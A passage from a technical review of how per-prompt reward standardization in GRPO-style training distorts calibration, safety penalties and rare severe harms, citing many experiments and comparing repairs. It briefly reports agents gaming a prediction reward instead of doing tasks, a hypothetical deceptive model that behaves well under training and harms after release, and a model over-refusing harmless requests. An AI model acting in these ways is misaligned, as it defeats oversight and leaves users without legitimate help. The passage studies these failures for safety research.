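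With two outcomes and closely clustered forecasts, the drift continues because the formula's target moves as the forecasts approach it. If the true probability is 70% and the forecasts are near 70%, the target is about 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target is about 93%.

With three or more outcomes, the error can take other forms. If three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, spreads of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would give a target of 71%, 21% and 7%, which is overconfident. Reversing the spreads would give 26%, 32% and 42%, so the least likely outcome would get the highest probability. The proof assumes that every response in the group is based on the same evidence, which doesn't quite hold for agents that each run their own searches.

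### Forecasters trained with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with a simple policy that chose one of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, for each of 20 kinds of question. The reward was the log score. With standardization, the policy learned to answer 1% for every kind whose true rate was below one half and 99% for the rest. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. If true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 1% or 99% in this way gives an error of 0.24, so the policy was about as miscalibrated as the derivation predicts.

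They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, but accuracy was similar, at 67% with the division and 68% without it. In their analysis, the distortion is small when forecasts are spread evenly over the whole range and grows as the forecasts concentrate.

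*ALPHABET* tests the effect on a much larger model and on real events. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search a news archive and assign probabilities to the possible outcomes of questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model could search only articles available on the forecast date. They trained it on 1,028 events, with 16 forecasts per group, and tested it on 230 later events.

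To isolate the division, they compared two pairs of runs, one with a Brier reward and one with a log reward. Within each pair, only the division differed. These are the results on 3,188 test forecasts, where a lower Brier loss and a higher log score are better:

| Measure | Brier reward, standardized | Brier reward, centered | Log reward, standardized | Log reward, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
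| Brier loss | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.779 | 0.687 |
| Log score | −2.005 | −1.515 | −2.127 | −1.542 |
| Unusable answers | 121 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

The division worsened both scores under both rewards. With the log reward and the division, the model finished training with a higher Brier loss than it started with (0.731), and slightly higher than the loss from giving every outcome the same probability (0.771).

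With the Brier reward, about half of the gap in Brier loss comes from unusable answers, which count as the worst possible forecast. When they are excluded, the loss is about 0.71 with the division and 0.67 without it. When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were usable in both runs, the division still did significant harm under each reward.

The models picked the most likely outcome about equally well, with no significant difference in accuracy in either pair. Ye and colleagues split the Brier loss into reliability, which measures how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Most of the added loss came from worse reliability. The standardized models reported more extreme probabilities, as the two-outcome derivation predicts. The confidence intervals don't cover variation between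 training runs, but the same pattern appeared under two rewards, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Other forecasting researchers had already dropped division by the standard deviation. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) argued that it shrinks the rare, large penalties that teach a model not to be overconfident. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) only center their rewards, to keep the incentives that the scoring rule creates.

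In one study, training the same 120-billion-parameter model under five proper scoring rules produced noticeably different forecasters. Calibration error ranged from 0.043 with the log score to 0.095 with a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50%, although the main comparison had only one run per rule. Per-prompt standardization would remove much of the difference between the rules, because when the forecasts in a group are close together, they get nearly the same advantages under every rule.

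### When a whole group fails

All the responses in a group can also fail. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, from July 2026, studies agents that earn 10 for completing a simulated household task and 0 for failing. At each step, the agent also predicts what it will see next and earns a tenth of the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. Over an episode, these changes add up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, so the total prediction reward can't exceed 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

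According to the paper, this limit on the total doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails, because standardization then enlarges the prediction reward, as it did the length penalty in Yu's maths runs. The agents then learn to keep their surroundings predictable. They complete fewer tasks, so more groups fail entirely and the prediction reward comes to dominate training. By the end, the agents predicted perfectly but completed almost no tasks.

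A 4-billion-parameter agent trained with the prediction reward and the division succeeded in 0.7% of 140 test games. Training without the division raised the success rate to 52.9%, while keeping the division but dropping the groups in which every attempt failed raised it to 40.7%. Three standardized agents with no prediction reward scored between 40.7% and 48.6%. So the collapse required all three: the prediction reward, the division and the all-failed groups. Removing the division after an agent had collapsed did not restore its performance.

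The paper also reports results for other training methods with the same prediction reward. Training did not collapse with PPO, RLOO or REINFORCE++, which divides by a batch-wide spread, but it did with a method that kept the group-level division. Each method was run only once, but the results fit the diagnosis.

Shared luck may make this failure more likely by producing more groups in which every attempt fails. Sakib trained a 2-billion-parameter agent to handle customer requests with tools that sometimes broke. When all eight attempts shared the same schedule of faults, 52–54% of groups had identical rewards, compared with about 13% when each attempt had its own schedule. Those groups had no effect on training because the only reward was for success. Standardization would have enlarged any small secondary reward in all of them.

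### When separate draws avoid the problem

Drawing luck separately for each response puts lucky and unlucky responses in the same group, where the same divisor applies to both. This helps if most groups contain the possible outcomes in roughly their true proportions. If there are only two reward values, it also works for any group size, according to the result from *Self-Retrospection Distillation*.

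When an agent predicts whether its own attempts will succeed, each prediction can have a separate outcome, unlike forecasts of a single election. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) scores each attempt's stated confidence against whether that attempt succeeded. In groups of eight, only 6% of groups contain no failure if 30% of attempts fail, but 92% contain none if 1% fail. In groups without a failure, standardization pushes the stated risk of failure towards zero, exactly as a shared outcome would. Rare events therefore require very large groups as well as separate outcomes.

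Separate draws also have a drawback. Sakib ran another experiment in which the grader wrongly failed 10% of correct attempts. With separate draws, 56% of the groups whose attempts were all correct contained a false difference in reward, and standardization turned each of these differences into full-sized advantages. With a shared draw, the grader failed all the correct attempts in a group or none, so no such group contained a false difference.

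In the experiment with broken tools, sharing the faults raised the final success rate from 61.8% to 66.8% over three pairs of runs, but it missed Sakib's preregistered target for faster learning. All these runs used standardization, but they don't contradict the example of the careless agent, because the reward depended only on success or failure and no mistake was much worse than another.

Sakib also proves that with centering alone, the expected update is the same for shared and separate draws, so the choice between them affects only the noise. With standardization, the choice can also change what the policy learns.

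## Which changes to training keep the lost information?

A developer who knows that a dose error matters a hundred times as much as a comma error can try to make training reflect that difference. The most obvious method has no effect, and most others recover only part of the information that standardization removes.

### Weighting important prompts

Multiplying every reward on the dose question by 100 leaves its advantages unchanged, because standardization cancels any such factor.

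*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* describes KAPPO, a method that this cancellation would defeat. KAPPO trains a model so that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. It multiplies the reward for a right answer by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the success rate that the ideal trained policy would have on that problem. With k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 for a problem with a 10% success rate and 0.004 for one with a 90% success rate. Standardization would cancel both multipliers, so the harder problem would no longer get 729 times the weight of the easier one.

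The paper gives three ways to keep this information. First, the program can multiply the advantages after the division. Because GRPO clips changes in a response's probability but not the advantage itself, this scales the prompt's contribution to the update by exactly the multiplier. Second, the program can leave out the division. Third, it can divide the prompt's KL penalty by the multiplier. This lets the policy move further from the reference model on important prompts, but it doesn't give their rewards more influence over parameters shared with other prompts.

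Sampling the dose question 100 times as often has the same expected effect as multiplying its advantages by 100. Sampling more often makes the update less noisy, but the program has to generate and grade 100 times as many answers to that question.

Weighting a prompt doesn't distinguish serious mistakes from trivial ones on that prompt. In a group of eight, the lowest possible advantage is −2.65, and a weight of 100 makes it −265 whether the one bad answer is lethal or slightly clumsy.

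### One unit for all prompts

Subtracting each prompt's mean reward without dividing preserves the ratio between the penalties for a dose error and a comma error. So does dividing the centered rewards by a fixed number, as Plan-R1 does, or by one number computed over the whole batch. In all three cases, the grader's scores must be comparable across prompts.

Lin and colleagues chose a batch-wide divisor to preserve a weight. They train agents that zoom into large photographs, using sets of up to three versions of a photo that differ in one small object. For example, a woman might hold up a smartphone, a calculator or a television remote, so an agent that always guesses "smartphone" is right on only one version. Their method multiplies the advantages on each version by a weight between 1 and 1.5, which grows with the share of correct answers on the other versions. All answers to one version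 get the same weight, so dividing by that version's own spread would cancel it.

The results for the batch-wide divisor are mixed. At the highest image resolution, the method solved 63.3% of the test sets, compared with 59.3% for GRPO applied to each version separately. At the lowest resolution, it solved 38.7%, compared with 44.0% for GRPO.

Lin and colleagues also trained without the extra factor, which nearly isolates the choice of divisor. GRPO then did better than the batch-wide version at every resolution, by 12.7 points at the lowest and 0.6 at the highest. On other image benchmarks, the batch-wide version did better in 13 of 14 comparisons. The rewards were 0 or 1 and groups had 4 to 12 answers, so the spreads of groups containing both rewards differed by less than a factor of two. Such a small change in weights does not obviously explain the 12.7-point gap.

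With a batch-wide divisor, a real catastrophe also shrinks the updates from every other prompt, as the faulty grader's reward of 1,000,000 did. In this batch of 32 groups of eight, 31 groups are evenly split between rewards of 1 and 0, and the last has seven equal rewards and one lower one:

| Loss on the one bad answer | Batch-wide spread | Advantage of the bad answer | Advantage of a right answer in the other groups |
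|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −1.8 | +1.01 |
| 100 | 5.9 | −14.9 | +0.085 |
| 10,000 | 585 | −15.0 | +0.00086 |

Increasing the loss from 100 to 10,000 hardly changes the bad answer's advantage, but it shrinks the other answers' advantages by a factor of 100. So the size of an outlier's advantage is still limited, although the limit has risen from 2.65 to about 15.

The ratios between prompts are correct within a step but not between steps, because dividing by the batch's standard deviation gives the advantages the same overall size whether or not the batch contains a disaster. Suppose every prompt offers the careless agent's choice, but the risk is 0.1% and the loss is 10,000. A careless response has an expected reward of about −9. If each batch has 1,024 responses in groups of 16, and half the responses are careless, about 60% of batches contain no disaster. Averaged over all batches,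 a careless response's advantage is +0.59, so training encourages carelessness. With centering alone, the average is −4.5.

A fixed divisor avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the sample. The developer has to choose it, though, and a real catastrophe will still produce a very large and noisy update.

### Avoiding division by tiny spreads

Some methods keep the division but stop it from enlarging trivial differences. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) train a controller for a hybrid vehicle's engine and battery. Their program divides by the spread or by a floor, whichever is larger. The floor is a constant multiple of the group's average absolute return, plus a small number.

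If the multiple is 0.1, the floor for returns of 99, 100 and 101 is about 10, and their advantages are −0.1, 0 and +0.1 instead of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Subtracting 100 from each return lowers the floor to about 0.07, which is below the spread, so the advantages are again −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The group's influence therefore depends on the grader's arbitrary choice of zero.

Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SCORP*, train a planner that coordinates several cars. Their program drops a group if its spread is at most 0.03, only centers it if the spread is between 0.03 and 0.06, and standardizes it if the spread is larger.

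Training collapsed after about 500,000 steps without these thresholds but ran for the full 10 million with them. The final planner had a collision rate of 1.89%, compared with 2.15% at the last checkpoint before the collapse and 2.04% before any reinforcement learning. These ablations compare single figures without error bars, but noise is unlikely to explain the collapse.

The rule preserves the size of reward differences only among groups with small spreads. The thresholds are roughly 10% and 20% of the typical spread, so the program still standardizes most groups and gives a collision no more weight than a moderate loss of speed in another scene. The rule also creates a jump in the size of advantages, so a group with a spread of 0.061 gets advantages about 17 times as large as a group with a spread of 0.059.

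### Several rewards in one sum

Many pipelines add up several rewards before standardizing. Suppose a response earns one point each for correct format and a correct answer, and the program samples two responses. Their totals might be 0 and 1, or 0 and 2. Standardization gives −1 and +1 in both cases, so a response that meets both goals gets no more credit than a response that meets one.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) standardizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then divides by a batch-wide spread. Before that division, totals of 0 and 1 become −1 and +1, and totals of 0 and 2 become −2 and +2. (The paper's figures are 0.71 and 1.41 because it divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation.) Centering alone would also separate these two cases.

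Liu and colleagues count how many different sets of advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces the most. More distinct values do not always mean more information about what the developer wants, however. Consider four responses:

| Response | Format | Answer | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO, before the batch-wide division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
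| Third | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GDPO ranks the third response higher only because correct answers are rarer than correct formats in this group. If the developer values both goals equally, the rewards themselves don't rank it higher.

One of the paper's examples is also mistaken. With format scores of 1, 1 and 0 and answer scores of 0, 0 and 1, every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO's advantages would not all be zero. But each answer score is 1 minus the format score, so with equal weights the two standardized rewards cancel and GDPO's advantages are zero too.

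The experiments favour GDPO more clearly. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. These are averages over five runs:

| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
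| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Removing the division lowered accuracy by less than a point but left the model unable to produce the required format. One likely reason is that the format reward can change the total by only 1, while the correctness reward can change it by 6, so format has little influence under centering. When a group's responses are equally correct, standardization turns differences in format into full-sized advantages. The same enlargement ruined Yu's maths runs, where the small reward favoured useless short answers, but here the small reward favoured a format the model needed to learn. The experiment did not test centering with a larger weight on format, which might have worked as well.

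GDPO lets developers weight the standardized rewards, but the weights can have little effect. In a maths experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded correct answers and responses of up to 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how many responses exceeded the limit, probably because length was much easier to learn than correctness.

Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the AIME competition rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer could make a helpfulness reward depend on safety in the same way. That dependence changes how responses rank within a group, so standardization can't cancel it.

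GDPO does not restore the stakes of a prompt, because it standardizes each reward within each prompt, which is the narrow normalization described earlier. The program could keep the ratio between safety differences on different prompts by centering each reward within the prompt and dividing the result by that reward's spread over the whole batch.

### A limit on the rate of violations

Developers can also treat safety as a constraint instead of another reward. They set the highest acceptable violation rate, such as 1%, and the program counts violations across the batch. A multiplier on the penalty rises while the rate is above the limit and falls while it is below. Because the program counts violations before any centering, the multiplier responds to the absolute violation rate.

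Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that if the program subtracts the weighted penalties from the reward and then standardizes the total, a penalty's effective weight no longer depends on its multiplier alone. The effective weight is the multiplier times the penalty's own spread, divided by the spread of the total.

If the responses in a group earn equal task rewards and differ only in whether they violate the constraint, the multiplier scales both the penalty and the standard deviation of the total reward. Standardization therefore cancels the multiplier, so raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 has no effect on that group.

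Raising one penalty's multiplier can also reduce the effective weight of another penalty. One of the paper's test environments is a grid in which an agent must avoid lava and keep its battery charged. Suppose the task reward and the two penalties are uncorrelated, each with a spread of 1 and a weight of 1. The total then has a spread of √3, or 1.73, so each has an effective weight of 0.58. If too many agents step on lava and the program raises the lava multiplier to 10, the total's spread becomes 10.1 and the battery penalty's effective weight falls to 0.10, even though its multiplier is still 1.

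Girgis and colleagues standardize the task reward and each penalty separately, then apply the multipliers. They report better adherence to the constraints in the grid, in a driving benchmark and in mathematical reasoning, with equal or better task performance. They acknowledge that this doesn't exactly preserve the original constrained objective, because each component is still divided by its own standard deviation on every prompt. Centering the components without dividing them would preserve it.

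A constraint on the rate of violations also ignores their severity. Each response counts as 1 if it violates the limit and 0 if it doesn't, so a fatal mistake raises the multiplier no more than a minor one. If every response in a group violates the limit, the standardized penalty is zero for all of them, however large the multiplier has become.

### A penalty outside the division

The program can instead apply a safety penalty after normalizing everything else. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, do this in T²-GRPO, which trains an agent to talk with simulated dementia patients. A separate judge checks each dialogue for serious violations, such as endorsing something unsafe. If the judge finds one, every turn in the dialogue gets a fixed negative advantage, −λ. Otherwise, the dialogue keeps its advantage for quality of care.

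These are the results for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on held-out scenarios:

| Training | Dialogues with a violation | Quality of care, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0.47 |
| GRPO on the summed rewards | 11.5% | 0.67 |
| GDPO | 7.6% | 0.74 |
| GDPO with the safety penalty | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| T²-GRPO without the safety penalty | 6.8% | 0.82 |
| T²-GRPO | 2.1% | 0.82 |

Adding the penalty cut violations by more than half under both GDPO and T²-GRPO. Quality fell slightly under GDPO but not under T²-GRPO, which also rewards each turn for calming the patient and replaces standardized rewards with ranks.

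The position of the penalty matters because it affects the policy gradient. On average, a fixed penalty of −λ for each violation pushes down the probability of a violation with the same strength λ on every prompt, because the penalty isn't divided by the spread of the prompt's rewards. CoRPO also gives failures negative advantages, but it does so by moving the baseline, which hardly changes the expected update. When all eight or sixteen dialogues in a group are violations, the fixed penalty also gives each one a negative advantage instead of zero.

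Song and colleagues state that a violating dialogue always gets a lower advantage than a clean one in the same group. This is guaranteed only if λ is above 5, because the quality advantage is the sum of five ranks, each between −1 and +1, so a clean dialogue could get as little as −5.

λ may need to be much larger when violations are rare. Suppose the careless agent gets a standardized advantage of +1 for skipping the check and −1 for running it, but −λ for a disaster. With λ = 10, training encourages carelessness unless the risk of disaster exceeds about 18%. To discourage a 1% risk, λ must exceed 199. Standardization scales the time saved to a full standard deviation, even if that time is worth almost nothing.

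Rownak and colleagues use a penalty that grows with the size of the violation, whereas a fixed penalty treats all violations alike. Their vehicle must end a trip with its battery close to a target charge. After normalization, they subtract a penalty proportional to how far the final charge is outside the permitted range, up to a cap. The penalty's weight rises when too few trips meet the target.

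They prove that violating trips have a lower average advantage than compliant ones if the weight exceeds twice the largest normalized advantage divided by the smallest violation. Small violations therefore require a large weight for this guarantee. If the largest advantage is 2 and the smallest violation is a hundredth of the tolerance, the weight must exceed 400. The method also gives compliant trips a fixed bonus, which can produce the same order with a smaller weight.

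On a simulated trip of 3,605 steps, the controller met the battery target in 75.4% of cases, by a measure of sustained success, compared with 27.4% for PPO with a learned penalty. The PPO baseline also differed in using a value network, which is hard to train over so many steps, so the placement of the penalty can't account for the whole difference.

The same design would work for a language model if a grader could score the severity of harm. Two lethal answers of different severity would then get different penalties on any prompt, unless both reached the cap.

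### The repairs compared

| Repair | Level | Stakes across prompts | Size of an outlier | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt weight before the division | Lost | Lost | Lost | Has no effect |
| Prompt weight after the division, or more frequent sampling | Lost | Restored as one number per prompt | Lost | Someone must rate every prompt |
| Centering only, or a fixed divisor | Lost | Restored | Restored | Noisy updates that depend on the reward's unit |
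| Batch-wide divisor | Lost | Restored within a step | Limited by batch size | One outlier shrinks all other updates |
| Floor or thresholds for the spread | Lost | Restored only among groups with small spreads | Lost | Thresholds need tuning |
| GDPO | Lost | Lost | Lost | Rarity within a group affects each reward's weight |
| Limit on violations, with a learned multiplier | Restored as a violation rate | Lost | Lost | Needs a reliable count of violations |
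| Fixed penalty outside the division | Restored as safe or unsafe | Restored as one penalty for every violation | Lost | Rare violations need a very large penalty |
| Graded penalty outside the division | Restored beyond the safety limit | Restored for violations | Restored up to the cap | Needs a grader that measures severity |

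## Does standardization hide rare severe harms, or are they never sampled?

Training can fail to remove a rare harm because standardization shrinks the penalty for it, or because the policy never produces it during training. Which happens depends mostly on how often the harm occurs and how it is spread across prompts.

### Three forms of rare harm

Suppose one in ten million of a model's responses is harmful. Very different models fit that description.

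The harm may be common on a rare kind of prompt. For example, a question about mixing two particular medicines might come up once in five million prompts, and half of the model's answers to it might be dangerous. Standardization removes the size of the gap between good and bad rewards, so in an evenly split group a dangerous answer is penalized no more than a wrong answer to a question about commas.

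The harm may instead be rare among responses to ordinary prompts. An agent might handle routine requests well but delete a user's files once in ten million attempts. In a group of eight, the deletion's advantage can't fall below −2.65 however low its reward is, so standardization removes information about how far the deletion's reward fell below the others.

Finally, every response in a group may share the harm. If one prompt in ten million concerns a drug for which the model always gives the same lethal dose, all the rewards in its group are equal, so standardization removes the whole signal, as centering alone would.

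### How many cases training contains

These are the expected numbers of harmful responses, assuming that they occur independently:

| Rate of harm | Cases in a million training responses | Chance that training contains none | Cases in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Almost zero | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in ten million | 0.1 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 99.9% | 1 |

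A harm that occurs once in ten million responses will not appear in most training runs, but it will appear about 100 times in a billion uses. No way of processing rewards can directly penalize a response that the policy never samples, though training may still make that response less likely by discouraging similar ones.

Harm on a rare kind of prompt is even easier to miss. A million responses in groups of eight come from only 125,000 prompts, so the medicine question has a 2.5% chance of appearing. If the program reuses the same 10,000 prompts throughout, the chance falls to 0.2%.

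If a severe harm occurs in one of every 10,000 responses, a million responses contain about 100 cases. Suppose each case lowers the reward by 100,000, and ordinary groups of eight are evenly split between rewards of 0 and 1. With standardization, the advantages of the 100 harmful responses sum to about −265, while the absolute values of the ordinary responses' advantages sum to about a million. With centering, the corresponding totals are −8.75 million and about 500,000. Small everyday gains can therefore outweigh the harm under standardization, as they did for the careless agent.

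Raw rewards give rare severe harms the right weight on average, but almost all of the signal comes from a few responses. If a harm occurs in one of every 10,000 responses, about 90% of batches of 1,024 contain no case. The full run typically contains 100 cases, give or take about 10, so the total penalty is fairly accurate. If the harm occurs in one of every ten million responses, nine runs in ten apply no penalty, and most of the others apply ten times the average. Averaging over many runs would give the right penalty, but a developer usually does only one.

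The optimizer can also undo part of the benefit of raw rewards. Adam divides each parameter's updates by the size of its recent gradients. At the default settings, one huge gradient after many small ones therefore moves a parameter by a total of about 32 times the learning rate, whether the penalty for the harm was 100,000 or ten million. The same gradient can then shrink ordinary updates for thousands of steps.

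### Why the last harmful responses are hard to remove

The policy samples harmful responses less often as training succeeds. Suppose one parameter controls whether an answer is harmful, the probability of harm is p, and each harmful answer lowers the reward by d. When p is small, a step of centered training lowers p by about ηdp², where η is the learning rate. One factor of p arises because the policy rarely samples the harm, and the other because changing the parameter has little effect on a small probability.

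So 1/p grows by a constant amount per step. Cutting the rate of harm from 1% to 0.1% raises 1/p by 900, but cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% raises it by 9,000 and takes ten times as long. Standardized training slows down in the same way when harm is too rare to appear twice in a group. With groups of eight and a loss of 1,000, centering is about 330 times as fast as standardizing at the same learning rate, but each further tenfold reduction still takes ten times as long as the last.

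Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of stall in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to continue the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so they could calculate the exact probability of a bad output, usually a swear word. RLOO and PPO reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RLOO only centers the rewards, so standardization can't explain the stall.

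RePULSe trains a second model to produce low-scoring responses that the policy is still fairly likely to give, then lowers the policy's probability of giving them. In the two-token experiment, the probability of a bad output kept falling to a much lower level, while the average reward was nearly the same as with the other methods.

Zhao and colleagues also trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. At low rates of bad output, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and bad outputs than ordinary training, even though it updated the policy half as often. It also did better than ordinary training with harsher penalties for low rewards.

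This is the best evidence that sampling limits training more than penalty size does, but the models were small and their responses had at most 100 tokens. Zhao and colleagues also expect the second model to learn less when the original model rarely misbehaves, which is when the second model is most needed.

### Training on the worst cases

Some methods maximize conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead of the average reward. CVaR is the average reward over the worst share α of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) uses this objective because an ordinary average lets good responses make up for harmful ones.

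The researchers trained GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to complete film reviews positively and to continue toxic text without toxicity. Training first used whole batches, so that the model could learn from good responses, and then gradually narrowed to the prompts with the worst results. In two illustrated GPT-2 experiments, the method beat ordinary training most clearly on the riskiest prompts.

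CVaR changes the weight of a harm but not how often it appears. If one response in 10,000 contains a harm that lowers its reward by 100,000, the average reward falls by 10 and the CVaR at 1% falls by about 1,000. But if the harm occurs once in ten million responses, the worst 1% of a batch of 1,024 usually consists of about ten merely poor responses. The program also has to select the worst cases using raw rewards, because standardized rewards don't show how severe a harm is.

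In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model whose α the user can change after training. They compute CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. This puts more weight on harm that is rare among the responses to a prompt, but a rare kind of prompt still has little influence on the average. Ranking responses to different prompts together could give such a prompt more weight, if it appears in the batch.

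Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or very small observations, is a way to extrapolate to outcomes outside the sample. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) applies it to financial hedging. The method fits a curve to the costs above a high threshold, extends the curve to estimate the CVaR, and changes the policy to reduce that estimate.

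For example, suppose 5% of costs exceed 10, and we want the average of the worst 0.01%. A sample of 1,000 contains, on average, 50 costs above 10 but only 0.1 from the worst 0.01%. The fitted curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ, which measures how slowly costs become rarer as they grow. With σ = 2, the estimate is 24 if ξ is 0, but 185 if ξ is 0.5. A modest error in the shape can therefore change the estimate severalfold.

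The method also doesn't scale to language models as it stands. It estimates the gradient by changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the simulation, which would take billions of simulations per update.

### Estimating harms before they appear

A developer can sometimes estimate the rate of a harm without waiting for it to occur. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They used transformers with one to four layers and found the true probabilities by testing about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have estimated zero.

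The best methods used importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output and gives each one less weight to correct for this. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations, which don't need to find an input that produces the output, did worse but still beat ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that the better of these extrapolation methods can be biased because it treats two uncorrelated parts of the activations as if they were independent.

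*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead measures how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful response. Even if every sampled response is a refusal, one prompt may have a 1% chance of producing instructions for a dangerous chemical and another a 0.001% chance. The paper fits a line to the transformed probabilities of the ten riskiest prompts in a test set, then extends it to predict the probability for the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

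When 900 prompts were used to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Both sets contained the same kind of prompts, so the result doesn't cover users who change their behaviour after release.

The forecasts can also fail without any such change. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven language models they tested. A forecast can be too low when the small test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that is much riskier than the rest.

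Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. At each step, the program splits a large set of inputs into a small test set and a larger set that simulates deployment. It predicts the highest risks in the larger set and uses the prediction error as the training loss. To keep the model from becoming riskier to fit the forecast, it applies a gradient to an input's risk only if that would lower the risk.

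In an experiment where the model had to keep a password secret, training reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60. In a gridworld with rare traps, the error fell by a factor of 14. In both settings, worst-case risk fell about as much as it did when training minimized risk directly, or more. But the loss can only reflect risks on inputs in the training set, so this method still requires finding rare kinds of prompts.

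### Making a rare harm common

Developers can look for prompts that cause harm and add them to the training set. Suppose they find 100 questions like the one about mixing medicines and add them to 10,000 ordinary prompts. If half the model's answers to these questions are dangerous, each pass through the training set with groups of eight produces about 400 dangerous answers. About 99% of the groups for these questions contain both safe and dangerous answers, so the model can learn from them even with standardization.

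Questions of this kind now appear about 50,000 times as often as in real use. To estimate the original average reward, the program would have to multiply their contributions by about 1/50,000. This estimate would be much less noisy than one that relied on the question appearing by chance. Like any prompt weight, this factor has to be applied after the per-prompt division.

Wu and Hilton point out that finding inputs that cause a harm and training on them is essentially adversarial training. This usually doesn't correct for how rare those inputs are, so the harm counts for far more than its natural frequency. In effect, the developer brings severity back into training by choosing how often each kind of prompt appears, though standardization still hides differences in severity between the added prompts.

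Adversarial prompts expose harms that are common on rare inputs. RePULSe complements them by using a second model to search for rare harmful responses to a given prompt.

A model trained on hard prompts found by one method may still be vulnerable to those found by another. A deceptive model might also behave well whenever it detects training and cause harm only in response to a cue that appears after release. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing severe failures can itself be dangerous.

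Training on harmful requests can also make a model too cautious. Chen and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with GRPO refused 25.6% of harmless requests. Their own method kept that rate between 0.4% and 1.2%.

### An experiment that seems to be missing

Five arXiv searches of papers from mid-2025 onwards found no language-model experiment that varied harm severity and compared training with and without standardization. The searches did not cover the wider web, so such an experiment may exist elsewhere.

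The closest controlled language-model experiments did not involve harm. Ye and colleagues studied forecasting, and Li and colleagues studied the quality and variety of responses. The driving experiment by Tang and colleagues did involve harm, but its reward treated all collisions alike.

*AdsWorldEngine* (2026) addresses mistakes of unequal severity in a less dangerous setting. It trains a language model to decide when a chatbot should show an advertisement, and penalizes an unwanted advertisement more than a missed opportunity. Only one of these mistakes is possible on any given prompt, so dividing by the spread of that prompt's rewards would cancel the difference between the penalties. The paper omits the division for this reason.

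A direct test could use the same prompts and the same initial rate of harm in every run, and change only the penalty, for example from 1 to 10 to 1,000. The harmful behaviour should bring a small benefit, so that the policy faces a trade-off. If the theory is right, a larger penalty should reduce the rate of harm with centering but have little effect with standardization. Because severe cases are rare and raw rewards are noisy, the experiment would need repeated runs.

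### Which problem comes first?

When a harm occurs in around one in ten million responses, the main problem is that training rarely samples it. If a run contains no harmful response, switching from standardization to centering makes no difference to that harm. RLOO stalled in the two-token experiment even though it doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards.

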